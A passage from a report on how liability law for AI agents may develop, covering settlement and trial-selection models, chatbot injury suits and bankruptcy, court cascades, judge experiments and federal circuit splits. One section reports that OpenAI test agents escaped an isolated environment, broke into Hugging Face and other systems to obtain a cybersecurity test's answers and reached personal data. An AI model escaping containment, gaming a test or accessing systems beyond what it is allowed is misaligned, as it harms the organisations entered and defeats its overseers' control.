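For AI agents, the most important prediction is that a party with more at stake wins more than half of its trials. Lee and Klerman proved this too, again for the limiting case. The empirical evidence is weak. Daniel Kessler and colleagues found that plaintiffs' win rate at trial was 3.8 per cent lower when the defendant had more at stake, a result of borderline statistical significance. Doctors, who probably risk their reputations as well as damages, win most malpractice trials. But they also tend to know more than their patients about what went wrong, which alone could explain their success.

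In the mid-1980s other economists built models around such differences in knowledge. The legal scholar Steven Shavell later published a simple version with two types of claim. To apply it to AI, suppose that half the victims have strong claims, with an 80 per cent chance of winning at trial, and half have weak claims, with a 20 per cent chance. The developer can tell from the agent's logs which claims are strong, but the victims do not know. Damages are again $10 million, a trial costs each side $1 million, and settling costs nothing. A victim who can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand does best to ask for $9 million. A developer facing a strong claim expects to lose that much by going to trial, so it pays. A developer facing a weak claim expects to lose only $3 million, so it goes to trial. Plaintiffs therefore win 20 per cent of trials, though they would have won half if every case had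 been tried.

In this kind of model, lopsided cases go to court if they favour the better-informed side, while in Priest and Klein's, close cases do. Klerman and colleagues combined the two approaches in a model where both sides have imperfect but overlapping information and bargain under set rules. In most versions, close cases again went to trial most often, but the win rate depended on the bargaining rules. A side that could make a final offer settled nearly all the cases it was likely to lose and won more than half of those that went to trial.

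A developer has more at stake than the plaintiff and better information, and each advantage should make it win most of the cases that go to trial. A rule requiring developers to hand over logs would reduce the information advantage but would not change the difference in stakes.

Priest and Klein also thought selection was so strong that the share of trials plaintiffs win reveals nothing about the law. Klerman and Lee reject this because their own work shows that, under plausible conditions, plaintiffs win a larger share when the law shifts in their favour. They cite one direct test, by Peter Siegelman and John Donohue, who expected employment discrimination claims to be weaker in recessions, when dismissed workers have more trouble finding new jobs and are therefore more likely to sue. Plaintiffs did win a smaller share of trials in recessions, so the win rate gave some information about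 the underlying cases.

Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, finds this too optimistic. He shows that any win rate is possible, even when both sides are equally well informed and almost perfectly accurate. He also shows that plaintiffs can lose more often just after the law moves in their favour. His example follows, with figures added.

Suppose there are twelve claims, again with $10 million at stake in each and $1 million in trial costs for each side. The plaintiff has a 20 per cent chance of winning in four, a 50 per cent chance in another four and an 80 per cent chance in the rest, and only the developers know which claims are which. Plaintiffs do best to demand $9 million, which developers accept only for the four strongest claims. The other eight go to trial, where plaintiffs can expect to win 35 per cent. Then courts adopt a rule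 that helps plaintiffs, and three of the weakest claims rise to a 50 per cent chance. Seven claims now have that chance, so plaintiffs do better to demand $6 million, which developers accept for those seven and the four strongest. Only the one remaining weak claim goes to trial, and the expected win rate there falls to 20 per cent.

Klerman and Lee's result assumes that changes of this sort do not occur. Gelbach objects that this is more than one can fairly expect of a rule change that helps plaintiffs, and that models that satisfy the assumption are hard to distinguish from models that do not. If AI developers win eight of their first ten trials, their record will be poor evidence that the law favours them. The rules that courts announce are more reliable evidence, although they will come from an unusual set of cases.

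### Chatbot settlements, arbitration and bankruptcy

Chatbots account for the largest group of injury claims over conversational AI. They mostly talk with users rather than act in outside systems, so they are not agents in the sense used here, but the defendants are similar companies with similar reasons to settle. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its two founders and Google, alleging that her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after extensive and intimate exchanges with the company's chatbots. The suit prompted many others, and the parties later settled it, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The trial judge had let most of the claims proceed, but because of the settlement, no jury or appeals court would decide who was liable.

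Settling with one family does not prevent the next claim. Each new claim gives courts another chance to rule, so a company that wants to avoid a ruling has to keep settling. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported a suit alleging that Google's Gemini chatbot had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. Google has also settled at least one claim about an older technology. Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026) reports that YouTube, which Google owns, reached a deal with a minor who blamed the platform for damage to his mental health, shortly before what would have been the second trial of such a claim.

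In October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer in a court-supervised sale. A Chapter 11 filing generally pauses private lawsuits against the company, and injured people then wait alongside its other creditors. A state's action to enforce its laws can usually continue. Kentucky's attorney general has brought one, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Many AI developers and deployers are young companies, and some will run out of money before any court decides whether they were liable.

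Arbitration keeps some disputes out of court. The parties agree, often through a clause in the terms of service, to have a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a judge. Hearings are usually private, awards bind only the parties, and courts can set an award aside only on narrow grounds. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes most arbitration clauses enforceable. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that states could not refuse to enforce these clauses merely because they ruled out class actions, in which many people with small claims sue together.

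Arbitration's effect on precedent depends on who the victim is. A company like PocketOS, which lost its database to its own coding agent, will usually have a contract with the agent's supplier. If the contract contains an arbitration clause, a dispute over the loss may never reach a judge. The sawmill signed no such contract and can normally still sue. Courts will therefore probably hear mostly from victims who had no contract with the supplier, and decide fewer cases about how developers, deployers and users should share a loss.

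### The 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises allegations that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

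Many organisations may not know that an agent has been in their systems. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the earlier targets included a software repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

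Priest and Klein's analysis starts with existing disputes, so it leaves out harms that nobody notices. More AI harms probably drop out before they become disputes than through settlement, and easily noticed harms are more likely to become disputes. For example, a company will notice if an agent deletes a year of orders, but it may not notice if an agent quietly copies a customer list.

Hugging Face noticed the hack but didn't sue OpenAI. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive instead wanted $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by July 27, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). A payment in computing power can make a settlement easier if it costs OpenAI less to supply than it would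 cost Hugging Face to buy. The records would address the imbalance of information, and publishing them could help other victims, but a private deal on these terms would produce no ruling.

Governments responded faster than victims did. By August 3, fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had violated state consumer protection law (Kanchwala 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California announced an investigation in September and sued on November 16.

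The first reported lawsuit over the intrusion came from an AI safety group called LASST, rather than from a government or a company the agents had entered. On September 30 the group asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. Its central claim, that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", directly raises the question of attribution. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

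### Plaintiffs who want a ruling

The simple settlement model doesn't fit attorneys general and advocacy groups, because they want more than damages. Suppose the victim in the $10 million case also values winning a precedent. Without that motive, it would settle with the developer that has three times as much to lose, since it would accept $4.1 million and the developer would pay up to $5.7 million. If a favourable ruling is worth more than $3.2 million to the victim on top of the damages, its minimum rises above $5.7 million and the parties go to trial. A plaintiff who cares about future cases can thus cancel out much of the developer's incentive to settle.

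California's suit shows that damages may matter little to a public enforcer. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It would be far larger if the court counted every user whom OpenAI allegedly misled. California also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests its models. OpenAI cannot easily settle the demand for testing changes without agreeing to much of it.

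California's suit may not settle whether the agents' acts were legally OpenAI's own, or whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public and that developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards was itself wrongful. It relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. A judge could accept all of this without deciding either question. The case is also in a trial court, San Francisco Superior Court, so it could set binding precedent only on appeal.

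*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida calls its case the first brought by a state in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General), and the suit also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Several states suing one company under similar laws could produce comparable rulings fairly quickly. The states could also settle together, and attorneys general often end such suits with consent judgments, which are negotiated court orders that usually decide no disputed point of law. OpenAI says the California case singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and it has promised to work with the attorney general on industry standards.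 Such standards might reduce accidents sooner than a ruling would, but they would not settle who pays for the accidents that still happen.

Private lawyers are less reliable sources of precedent. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI providers, told Axios that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general". But a firm working on contingency also earns its fee if the case settles, and the client decides whether to settle. An advocacy group such as LASST has more reason to hold out for a ruling, but its difficulty is usually showing that it suffered a concrete injury of its own. If the court finds no such injury, it will dismiss the case without deciding liability.

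Interlocutory appeals, which take place before a case ends, can produce precedent before the parties settle. American appeals courts normally wait for a final judgment, but a federal trial judge can allow an earlier appeal if an order involves a controlling question of law, there is substantial ground for disagreement about it, and an immediate appeal could end the case sooner. The appeals court can still refuse to hear it. Whether software counts as a product is a good candidate for such an appeal because judges can answer the question while assuming that the victim's allegations are true.

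But parties also choose which disputes reach an interlocutory appeal. A developer that has failed to get a case dismissed can ask for an immediate appeal if it likes its chances, or settle if it doesn't. A victim who has lost on one claim faces a similar choice with less money to spend. On a question of state law, a federal appeals court will only predict how the state's high court would rule, unless it certifies the question to that court. Even then the parties can settle before the answer arrives, as they did after a federal appeals court asked Pennsylvania's high court about Amazon's liability for goods sold on its marketplace.

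## Why later courts copy earlier ones: models and experiments

If later courts copy the first few rulings on AI agents, a mistake in one of them could become the law in most states. Legal scholars and economists have given several reasons to expect copying, although judges in laboratory experiments paid little attention to precedent.

### How the past constrains the law

A process is path dependent if its result depends on the order of earlier events. Oona Hathaway (2001), in *Path Dependence in the Law*, argues that the common law is path dependent because courts obey higher courts, give weight to their own past decisions and look to other courts for guidance. She distinguishes three forms of path dependence.

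Economists say a process has increasing returns when each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. If Ohio's high court makes deployers strictly liable, a lawyer in Indiana can cite that decision to argue for the same rule. If Indiana's high court agrees, a lawyer in Michigan can cite both decisions.

The idea of evolutionary path dependence comes from biology, where long stable periods alternate with short bursts of change, and new forms develop from old ones even during the bursts. Similarly, a court deciding a case about an AI agent with thousands of subagents will probably adapt the law on employees or defective products, and that choice may still shape the rule decades later.

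In sequencing path dependence, the outcome depends on the order in which a court considers its options. For example, three judges might have to choose between strict liability for the deployer, negligence and no liability. Judge A wants victims paid, and ranks strict liability first, negligence second and no liability last. Judge B ranks negligence first, no liability second and strict liability last. Judge C dislikes vague standards, and ranks no liability first, strict liability second and negligence last. If the judges vote on two options at a time, strict liability beats negligence, negligence beats no liability, and no liability beats strict liability, each by two votes to one.

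If the court's first case is a choice between strict liability and negligence, it chooses strict liability. When a later case offers a choice between strict liability and no liability, it chooses no liability. If the first case is instead a choice between negligence and no liability, the court chooses negligence, then replaces it with strict liability in the later case. The same judges with the same opinions can therefore reach opposite rules depending on which case comes first, provided the court never reopens an option it has rejected.

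Hathaway concludes that courts should consider relaxing *stare decisis*, the practice of standing by earlier decisions, where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. AI agents are a good candidate because they are changing so quickly. But a judge who knows that a ruling will bind later courts has more reason to investigate carefully. Economists who have modelled this trade-off find that binding precedent can be better if careful early investigation does more good than persistent mistakes do harm. For AI agents, careful early investigation will probably do little good, because the first judges will rule before much evidence exists.

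John Bell, in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, accepts that law sometimes breaks with its past, but he also thinks an existing approach is harder to change when more of the law relies on it. Very little relies on any rule about AI agents yet, so the first courts to reconsider one will find it easier to replace than later courts will.

### A cascade of courts

A court may also copy an earlier ruling because it is evidence about the right answer. Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum (1999) modelled federal appeals courts this way in *Stampede to Judgment*. Each court has some private information about how the Supreme Court would interpret the law and also sees what other appeals courts have decided in similar cases. As decisions accumulate, courts rely more on them and less on their own information. They call this herding.

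A simplified version shows how quickly this can happen. Assume there is a right answer to whether a deployer must pay without proof of carelessness, and that a state high court studying the question alone would find it 70 per cent of the time. Before any court rules, both answers are equally likely to be right. The courts rule one after another, each knowing how the earlier ones ruled. A court that finds the evidence evenly balanced follows its own reading.

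Ohio rules first and finds the deployer liable, and then Indiana does the same. If Indiana had read the law as favouring the deployer, its reading would have offset Ohio's ruling, and it would have ruled for the deployer. We can therefore infer from its ruling that it read the law as favouring liability. Michigan comes next and reads the law as favouring the deployer.

Michigan now knows of two readings for liability and one against. If liability is right, the chance of that pattern is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. If it is wrong, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The probability that liability is right is therefore 0.147 / 0.210, or 70 per cent, so Michigan should follow Ohio and Indiana against its own reading.

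Michigan would have found liability whatever its own view, so its ruling gives the fourth court no new information. The fourth court is therefore in the same position and should also follow the earlier rulings, as should every court after it. Economists call this an information cascade.

The first two courts are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. When they agree, they are wrong about 16 per cent of the time (0.09 / 0.58), and every later court then repeats their mistake. If they disagree, their rulings cancel out and the third court is in the same position as the first.

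Herding makes convergence much more likely. At least eight of ten courts will reach the same answer 93 per cent of the time if they learn from one another in this way, but only 38 per cent of the time if each decides alone. When eight or more of the independent courts agree, however, they are almost never wrong.

A long list of agreeing courts may therefore prove little. Aaron-Andrew Bruhl's *Following Lower-Court Precedent* (2014) discusses the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a large group of moderately competent people can be very reliable if they judge independently. If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time and ten out of fifteen agree, the majority is right almost 90 per cent of the time. Bruhl objects that appeals judges do not judge independently, because they treat uniformity as a goal in itself. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit wrote in 1987 that it follows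 other circuits "whenever we can". In the earlier example, ten states that agreed independently would be wrong about once in 4,800 times, compared with about once in six for ten states in a cascade.

Federal judges want uniformity because they interpret the same statutes. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important that a rule "be settled than that it be settled right". State judges have less reason to want the same tort law as neighbouring states, although companies that deploy agents nationwide will argue for uniformity.

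### Who corrects the herd

Daughety and Reinganum warn that when lower courts herd on the wrong answer, the error may go uncorrected, because the Supreme Court rarely reviews questions on which they agree. Federal courts followed an early appeals ruling on internet companies' immunity, *Zeran v. America Online*, for decades without such a review. In Daughety and Reinganum's own example, however, the Supreme Court did correct the lower courts, finding a basic provision of a law unconstitutional after six appeals courts had upheld it.

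That description fits the Coal Act of 1992, which made some mining companies pay for retired miners' health care. In 1997, Eastern Enterprises challenged it in the First Circuit. Judge Selya, in *Eastern Enterprises v. Chater*, called the constitutional arguments "retreads" that had already failed in five other circuits, and the court rejected them too. The Supreme Court ruled for the company the next year. According to a later Department of Justice brief, the government then stopped requiring future payments from another company in a similar position.

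The case is weak evidence of herding. Five justices sided with Eastern without agreeing on a single constitutional ground, and four dissented, so six appeals courts could each have reached the opposite answer on their own. Courts can also agree without copying each other when a statute is clear. In a 2011 case in which nearly every circuit had read a statute the same way, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that "clarity of text produces unanimity of Circuits". That explanation applies less to AI agents, because most tort rules have no statutory text.

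Bruhl studied the Supreme Court's decisions from October 2010 to June 2013. The justices usually sided with the majority of lower courts, but it was not uncommon for them to reject the position of a lopsided majority. Lower-court agreement seems a fallible guide even on federal questions. On tort law, a state that has copied a bad rule has to wait for its own high court or legislature to correct it.

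### Reasons to doubt the cascade

Eric Talley, a law professor, argued in 1999 that courts would rarely meet the conditions for a cascade, partly because judges explain their decisions. A Michigan court that sees an Ohio court find liability can also read the opinion, and say so if the reasoning is poor.

Written reasons help, but they may not stop courts from copying a mistake. Suppose each court reads only the latest opinion closely and just counts the older rulings. Michigan follows Ohio and Indiana in imposing liability but admits that it reads the law the other way. If the fourth court agrees with Michigan's reading, it sees two readings on each side and follows its own, which ends the cascade. If either Michigan or the fourth court thinks liability is right, the cascade continues permanently. In this model, about 9 per cent of the cascades that survive this point are wrong, compared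 with 16 per cent when courts see only results.

How much a ruling's reasons help later judges depends on the information the earlier judge had. Many early AI rulings are trial judges' decisions on motions to dismiss, in which the judge assumes that the victim's allegations are true and asks whether the law would allow the claim. Such a ruling gives little guidance on who should finally pay, which a careful reader will notice, but a busy judge may simply count it along with the other rulings.

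Talley also pointed out that courts have different preferences. If Texas judges worry more than California judges about costs to business, they can learn little from a California ruling for the victim about which outcome they would prefer. This objection applies strongly to AI agents, because whether a deployer owes a duty to strangers is partly a question of values. Courts may then copy mostly from like-minded states, which would produce two or three blocs instead of a national rule. A ruling that goes against a court's usual leanings would have wider influence. If a court known for siding with business makes a deployer pay, judges elsewhere have better reason to think the victim's argument is strong.

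Talley's remaining safeguard is that an appeals court with better information can reject what the lower courts have done. In the cascade example, two agreeing courts are right 84 per cent of the time, so a court should trust its own reading over theirs only if it is more than 84 per cent reliable. A state high court with a full trial record might be that reliable. But for AI agents this is Talley's weakest objection, because developers can settle before an appeals court rules.

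Thin records also make the early rulings easier to reject. If the first courts are each right only 55 per cent of the time, two that agree will be right about 60 per cent of the time, and a court that is right more often than that should ignore them. A cascade built on such rulings should end as soon as one court hears a well-documented case. It will last longer if later judges treat a ruling on bare allegations like one made after a trial.

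Ambition can make judges less likely to follow earlier courts. *Careerist Judges* models judges who want a reputation for interpreting the law well and who know that an appeal may reveal whether they did. Such judges contradict earlier decisions more often than the evidence justifies, because disagreeing displays confidence in their own ability. AI cases attract publicity, so this temptation may be stronger than usual.

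### Judges in the laboratory

These models all assume that earlier rulings affect how judges decide. Experiments with real judges have found little sign of it.

In Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), about thirty US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the defendant and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 per cent between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics.

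Thirty judges is a small sample. In *Judges in the Lab*, Holger Spamann and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States. Each judge again had up to 55 minutes to decide an international criminal appeal and set a prison sentence. A computer recorded which documents the judge opened and randomly assigned three features of the case. The precedent, from a court of equal rank, went against, favoured or strongly favoured the defendant. The defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic. The file also contained a short, medium or long sentence as an anchor, a number that might pull the judge's own choice toward it.

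*Judges in the Lab* reports that precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than the effects of the legally irrelevant features. Judges from different countries used the documents differently and gave different kinds of reasons, but these differences did not consistently separate common-law countries, where precedent is officially a source of law, from civil-law countries, where codes have that role.

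In a third experiment, closer to tort, Klerman and Spamann (*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, 2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. The legal issue was which state's law applied. The researchers varied whether a firm rule or a flexible standard governed that choice, which outcome the law favoured and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, or that a rule constrained judges more than a standard did. This time sympathy had no effect.

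Judges behave differently in their own courtrooms, where appeals courts can reverse them and lawyers will complain. *Judicial Compliance in District Courts* examined US federal trial courts, which assign cases to judges at random, and concluded that judges are motivated to follow the law and not just their policy preferences. But trial judges mostly follow courts that can reverse them. In one sample of rulings from 1996 to 2018, federal trial judges were 26 times as likely to cite precedents from their own circuit as from another. Lock-in across state lines depends on persuasive precedent, which influences judges much less.

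### What a sentencing task leaves out

The experiments measured whether a judge upheld a conviction, how long a sentence the judge chose, or which party won. A court deciding the sawmill's case must also say, in words that later courts can apply, whether a furniture maker owes a duty to companies whose systems its agent enters, and how much supervision satisfies that duty. An experiment that records only outcomes cannot show whether judges copy those words.

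The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment wrote about a precedent that had not visibly changed their votes. If judges do the same in AI cases, a rule could spread from opinion to opinion even while each judge has other reasons for deciding who wins. Later courts reading those opinions would find a settled rule. Because convergence in this report means agreement on rules, the experiments are weaker evidence against lock-in than they first appear.

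The tasks also gave judges less than an hour and only one precedent, so they could not test whether five or ten agreeing courts carry more weight than one, which is the central claim of the cascade model. The judges decided alone, whereas state high courts decide in groups.

### When courts use the same AI tools

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the 2016 war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, the reverse of the result for the federal judges. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, quote the finding that the model performed much like law students. Posner and Saran do not take this as proof that GPT-4o would make a better judge, since a judge's willingness to depart from a rule can be a strength.

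Later studies support the same conclusion. Researchers gave the car accident case to a newer OpenAI model, which made no legal errors under either the rule or the standard, while the human judges made errors under both. In criminal sentencing, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model tested strayed less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. This result is better evidence of uniformity than of accuracy, although the study presents it as a sign of accuracy. A program that always gave the average sentence would score perfectly, even if judges were on average too harsh.

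University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an article on an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner, reports surveys suggesting that most federal judges already use AI in some capacity. According to Lawfare, judges who want the strongest models often have to rely on personal accounts or on the AI inside familiar legal research services. If many judges ask the same research service about liability for AI agents, it may give them the same few early rulings and much the same summary. If that service weighs precedent as heavily as GPT-4o did, it would strengthen human judges' weak tendency to copy earlier rulings.

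However, the tools do not always agree. *LLMs in Court* found that GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA gave different results on standard legal tasks, and that small changes in the wording of a question could change a model's legal conclusion. Those models are now old, but judges who use different products or frame their questions differently could still get different answers about the same accident.

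Shared tools would also make cascades wrong more often. Suppose courts in Ohio and Indiana both adopt the answer of one research tool that is right 70 per cent of the time. They will always agree, and they will both be wrong 30 per cent of the time. If a Michigan court assumes they reached their answers independently, it will put the chance of error at 16 per cent and follow them.

Michigan could correct for this if it knew which tool the other courts had used, but judges don't have to disclose that. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit reviewed a Texas election case. The trial judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in a case on Texas election law, but the appeals judges could not tell whether it was the same case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026).

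## Counts of federal circuit splits and how they end

Federal appeals courts routinely disagree about the same law, which they would seldom do if judges copied one another as readily as the cascade model implies. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) lists 97 decisions from 2025 opening or deepening a circuit split that still existed in July 2026. Researchers have followed samples of splits for years to see how they end, and their counts give rough odds for splits on federal questions about AI agents.

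### How a split forms

Three-judge panels decide almost all federal appeals. Under a rule called the law of the circuit, the first panel to publish an answer to a federal question binds every later panel in that circuit. When panels in two circuits disagree, each answer remains binding in its own circuit.

*How Circuits Can Fix Their Splits* (Sassman, 2020) describes a split in voting law. In 2000 a Tennessee man without a lawyer argued in the Sixth Circuit that he should not have to give his Social Security number to register to vote. The court held that only the federal government could enforce the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. Three years later a Georgia family, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, made the same claim in the Eleventh Circuit and won. The Eleventh Circuit criticised the Sixth for missing controlling Supreme Court precedents and departing from the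 Act's plain language. When a voting-rights group brought the question back to the Sixth Circuit in 2016, the panel did not weigh either court's reasoning, because the 2000 decision bound it. The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to review it.

This lock-in occurred within a single circuit and began with a case that one side argued without a lawyer. Federal law on AI agents could become fixed in the same way. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, for instance, may produce the first ruling in a split over whether a shopping agent needs the website's permission as well as the customer's. The first panel decision in each circuit will govern later cases there, even if agents work quite differently by then.

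### Ways out of a split

The Supreme Court can settle a split only if the party that lost in an appeals court asks for review, in a petition for certiorari, and at least four of the nine justices agree to hear the case. Besides a conflict, the Court looks for an important question and a case whose facts present it cleanly. In its 2024 term the Court received 3,856 cases and heard argument in 73. The twelve regional appeals courts published 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year.

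Sometimes nobody asks the Supreme Court to resolve a split. In Federal Tax Crimes' *On Conflicts, Certiorari and Marinello* (2017), a former Justice Department lawyer recalls losing a tax case, which created a split, and recommending that the government petition for review. The Solicitor General, who decides which cases the government takes to the Supreme Court, refused because the justices would "never understand" the provision.

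A circuit can also reverse itself, which normally requires its full court to rehear the question. *Twelve Sisters* (Shauku, 2018) gives an example from 2003, when the full Ninth Circuit conceded that one of its panels had misread a Supreme Court precedent and joined the other circuits. Such agreement may not last. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel replaced its own earlier ruling and joined four other circuits in holding that police do not conduct a "search" by pointing a thermal camera at a house. The Supreme Court then took the case and rejected the five circuits' view.

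Congress can end a split by amending the statute, but it rarely responds to appeals court decisions. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found 65 occasions between 1990 and 1998 when Congress passed a law to overrule or adopt an appeals court's decision. A split can also remain unresolved but stop affecting anyone, because the practice behind the disputes disappears and people stop litigating the question.

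### Three counts

Beim and Rader (2019), in *Legal Uniformity in American Courts*, studied splits that arose between 2005 and 2013. They took 136 splits from a law journal's regular list of new ones and traced every circuit and case involved in each. The Supreme Court resolved about a third, within three years of the split's beginning, and was more likely to resolve a split that was recent and spreading to more circuits. The other two-thirds kept producing litigation and did not fade on their own, and their chance of resolution did not rise as they aged.

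Shauku drew a different sample of 151 splits from a legal newspaper's monthly list of splits that judges had mentioned in their opinions. The splits were active between 1998 and 2010 in four fields, which were search and seizure, employment discrimination, labour law and securities law. By the end of 2015 the Supreme Court had ended 39 of them, circuits had converged on 6, and Congress had settled one, a 12-year disagreement about the deadline for moving a lawsuit from state to federal court. The remaining 105 were still open and were on average 20 years old. The oldest dated from 1962 and divided the Ninth Circuit from seven others over the use of outside evidence to interpret union contracts.

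The Court reviewed about a third of the splits in securities law and in employment discrimination, but fewer than a fifth of those in labour law and in search and seizure. Half of the 46 splits that ended had lasted six years or more, longer than Beim and Rader's figure of three years. Much of the difference comes from how the splits were sampled. Shauku's method picked up old splits that courts were still discussing, so it overrepresents long-lasting ones. More than half of the 151 had begun before 1998. Beim and Rader tracked splits from when they began, which gives a better idea of what happens to a new one, but they could not observe any split for several decades.

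The most reassuring count comes from Arthur Hellman, a law professor who studied unresolved conflicts for the federal courts' research arm at the request of Congress. He started with petitions the Supreme Court had refused to hear in its 1988 to 1990 terms. Some came from a random sample, and the others were cases in which Justice Byron White had dissented from the refusal. According to Shauku, the follow-up published in 1998 traced 201 conflicts. Courts or Congress had resolved 62, and another 63 had ended on their own because the issue had disappeared or there was no longer any sign of disagreement. Of the remaining 76, Hellman thought at most 50 had features that might make them intolerable, such as imposing costs on companies that do business in several circuits.

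### Why Hellman's picture is milder

Hellman and Shauku differ partly because they started with different disputes. Hellman's sample included conflicts that appeared in petitions the Supreme Court had refused, whether or not courts would face the issue again. Shauku included only splits that judges were still mentioning, which left out splits that had already ended. Hellman also ignored cases in which the losing side never petitioned, thinking that few deserved the Court's attention. Shauku replies that a litigant may find a petition too expensive even when the rule affects many people. That could easily happen with AI agents, where an individual victim may have lost only a few thousand dollars.

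They also disagree about when a split is over. For Shauku, a split ends only through Supreme Court review, convergence of the circuits or action by Congress. Under that rule, a split that courts last discussed in 2009 would still be open in 2015, even if nobody had litigated it since. Hellman would probably have considered it over. Beim and Rader's evidence of continuing litigation is a useful check on Hellman's optimism, but a later case can apply one side's precedent without anyone caring that another circuit disagrees.

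Shauku and Hellman are closer on how many splits matter. Shauku called a split legally significant if the choice of rule would decide cases or systematically favour one kind of litigant. Of the 151 splits, 42 per cent, or about 63, were significant in this sense as well as unresolved and potentially costly. Hellman's 50 conflicts are 25 per cent of 201.

### Which splits the Court takes

*Which Splits?* uses computer analysis to study the reasons the Supreme Court gave in its opinions from 1925 to 2022 for taking cases to resolve conflicts. It finds that the Court pays particular attention to the meaning of statutes, especially those that apply widely across the economy and the population. This pattern stays fairly steady when new justices arrive. Tax cases make up a significant share of the cases taken to resolve conflicts, even though the justices reportedly find them unappealing. The constitutional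 cases that the Court takes for their importance change much more with its membership.

Supreme Court opinions explain why the Court accepted a case, so they are only indirect evidence of which splits it leaves unresolved. Beim and Rader's sample includes both resolved and unresolved splits. Splits about economic activity in that sample were about 31 per cent more likely to end in a Supreme Court ruling than splits about criminal procedure.

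If appeals courts disagree about whether an AI agent's unauthorised access counts as its user's under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Supreme Court would have good reason to take the case. The Act covers almost everyone who uses a computer, businesses sue each other under it, and the Court has already settled one long split over its meaning. The Court would be less likely to take a question that mattered only to one small industry.

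### Questions that never divide the circuits

A count of splits cannot show how often courts agree. *The Path of Law* (Taboni 2025) partly fills this gap with a collection of more than 1,300 decisions in which an appeals court faced a question new to its circuit, on issues active between 1993 and 2021. Circuits split on 35 per cent of the issues.

Courts sometimes agree because they dislike creating a split. *Uncompelling Uniformity* discusses *United States v. Thomas*, in which the Tenth Circuit read a statute by its ordinary meaning and cited its reluctance to create splits as further support.

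The absence of a split does not establish convergence, because only two or three circuits may have ruled. Conversely, if nine circuits agree and one does not, all three counts would record an open split, even though nine out of ten exceeds the four-fifths threshold for convergence. The counts also leave out how many people live under each rule and how many disputes settle without anyone testing the rule.

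### Percolation

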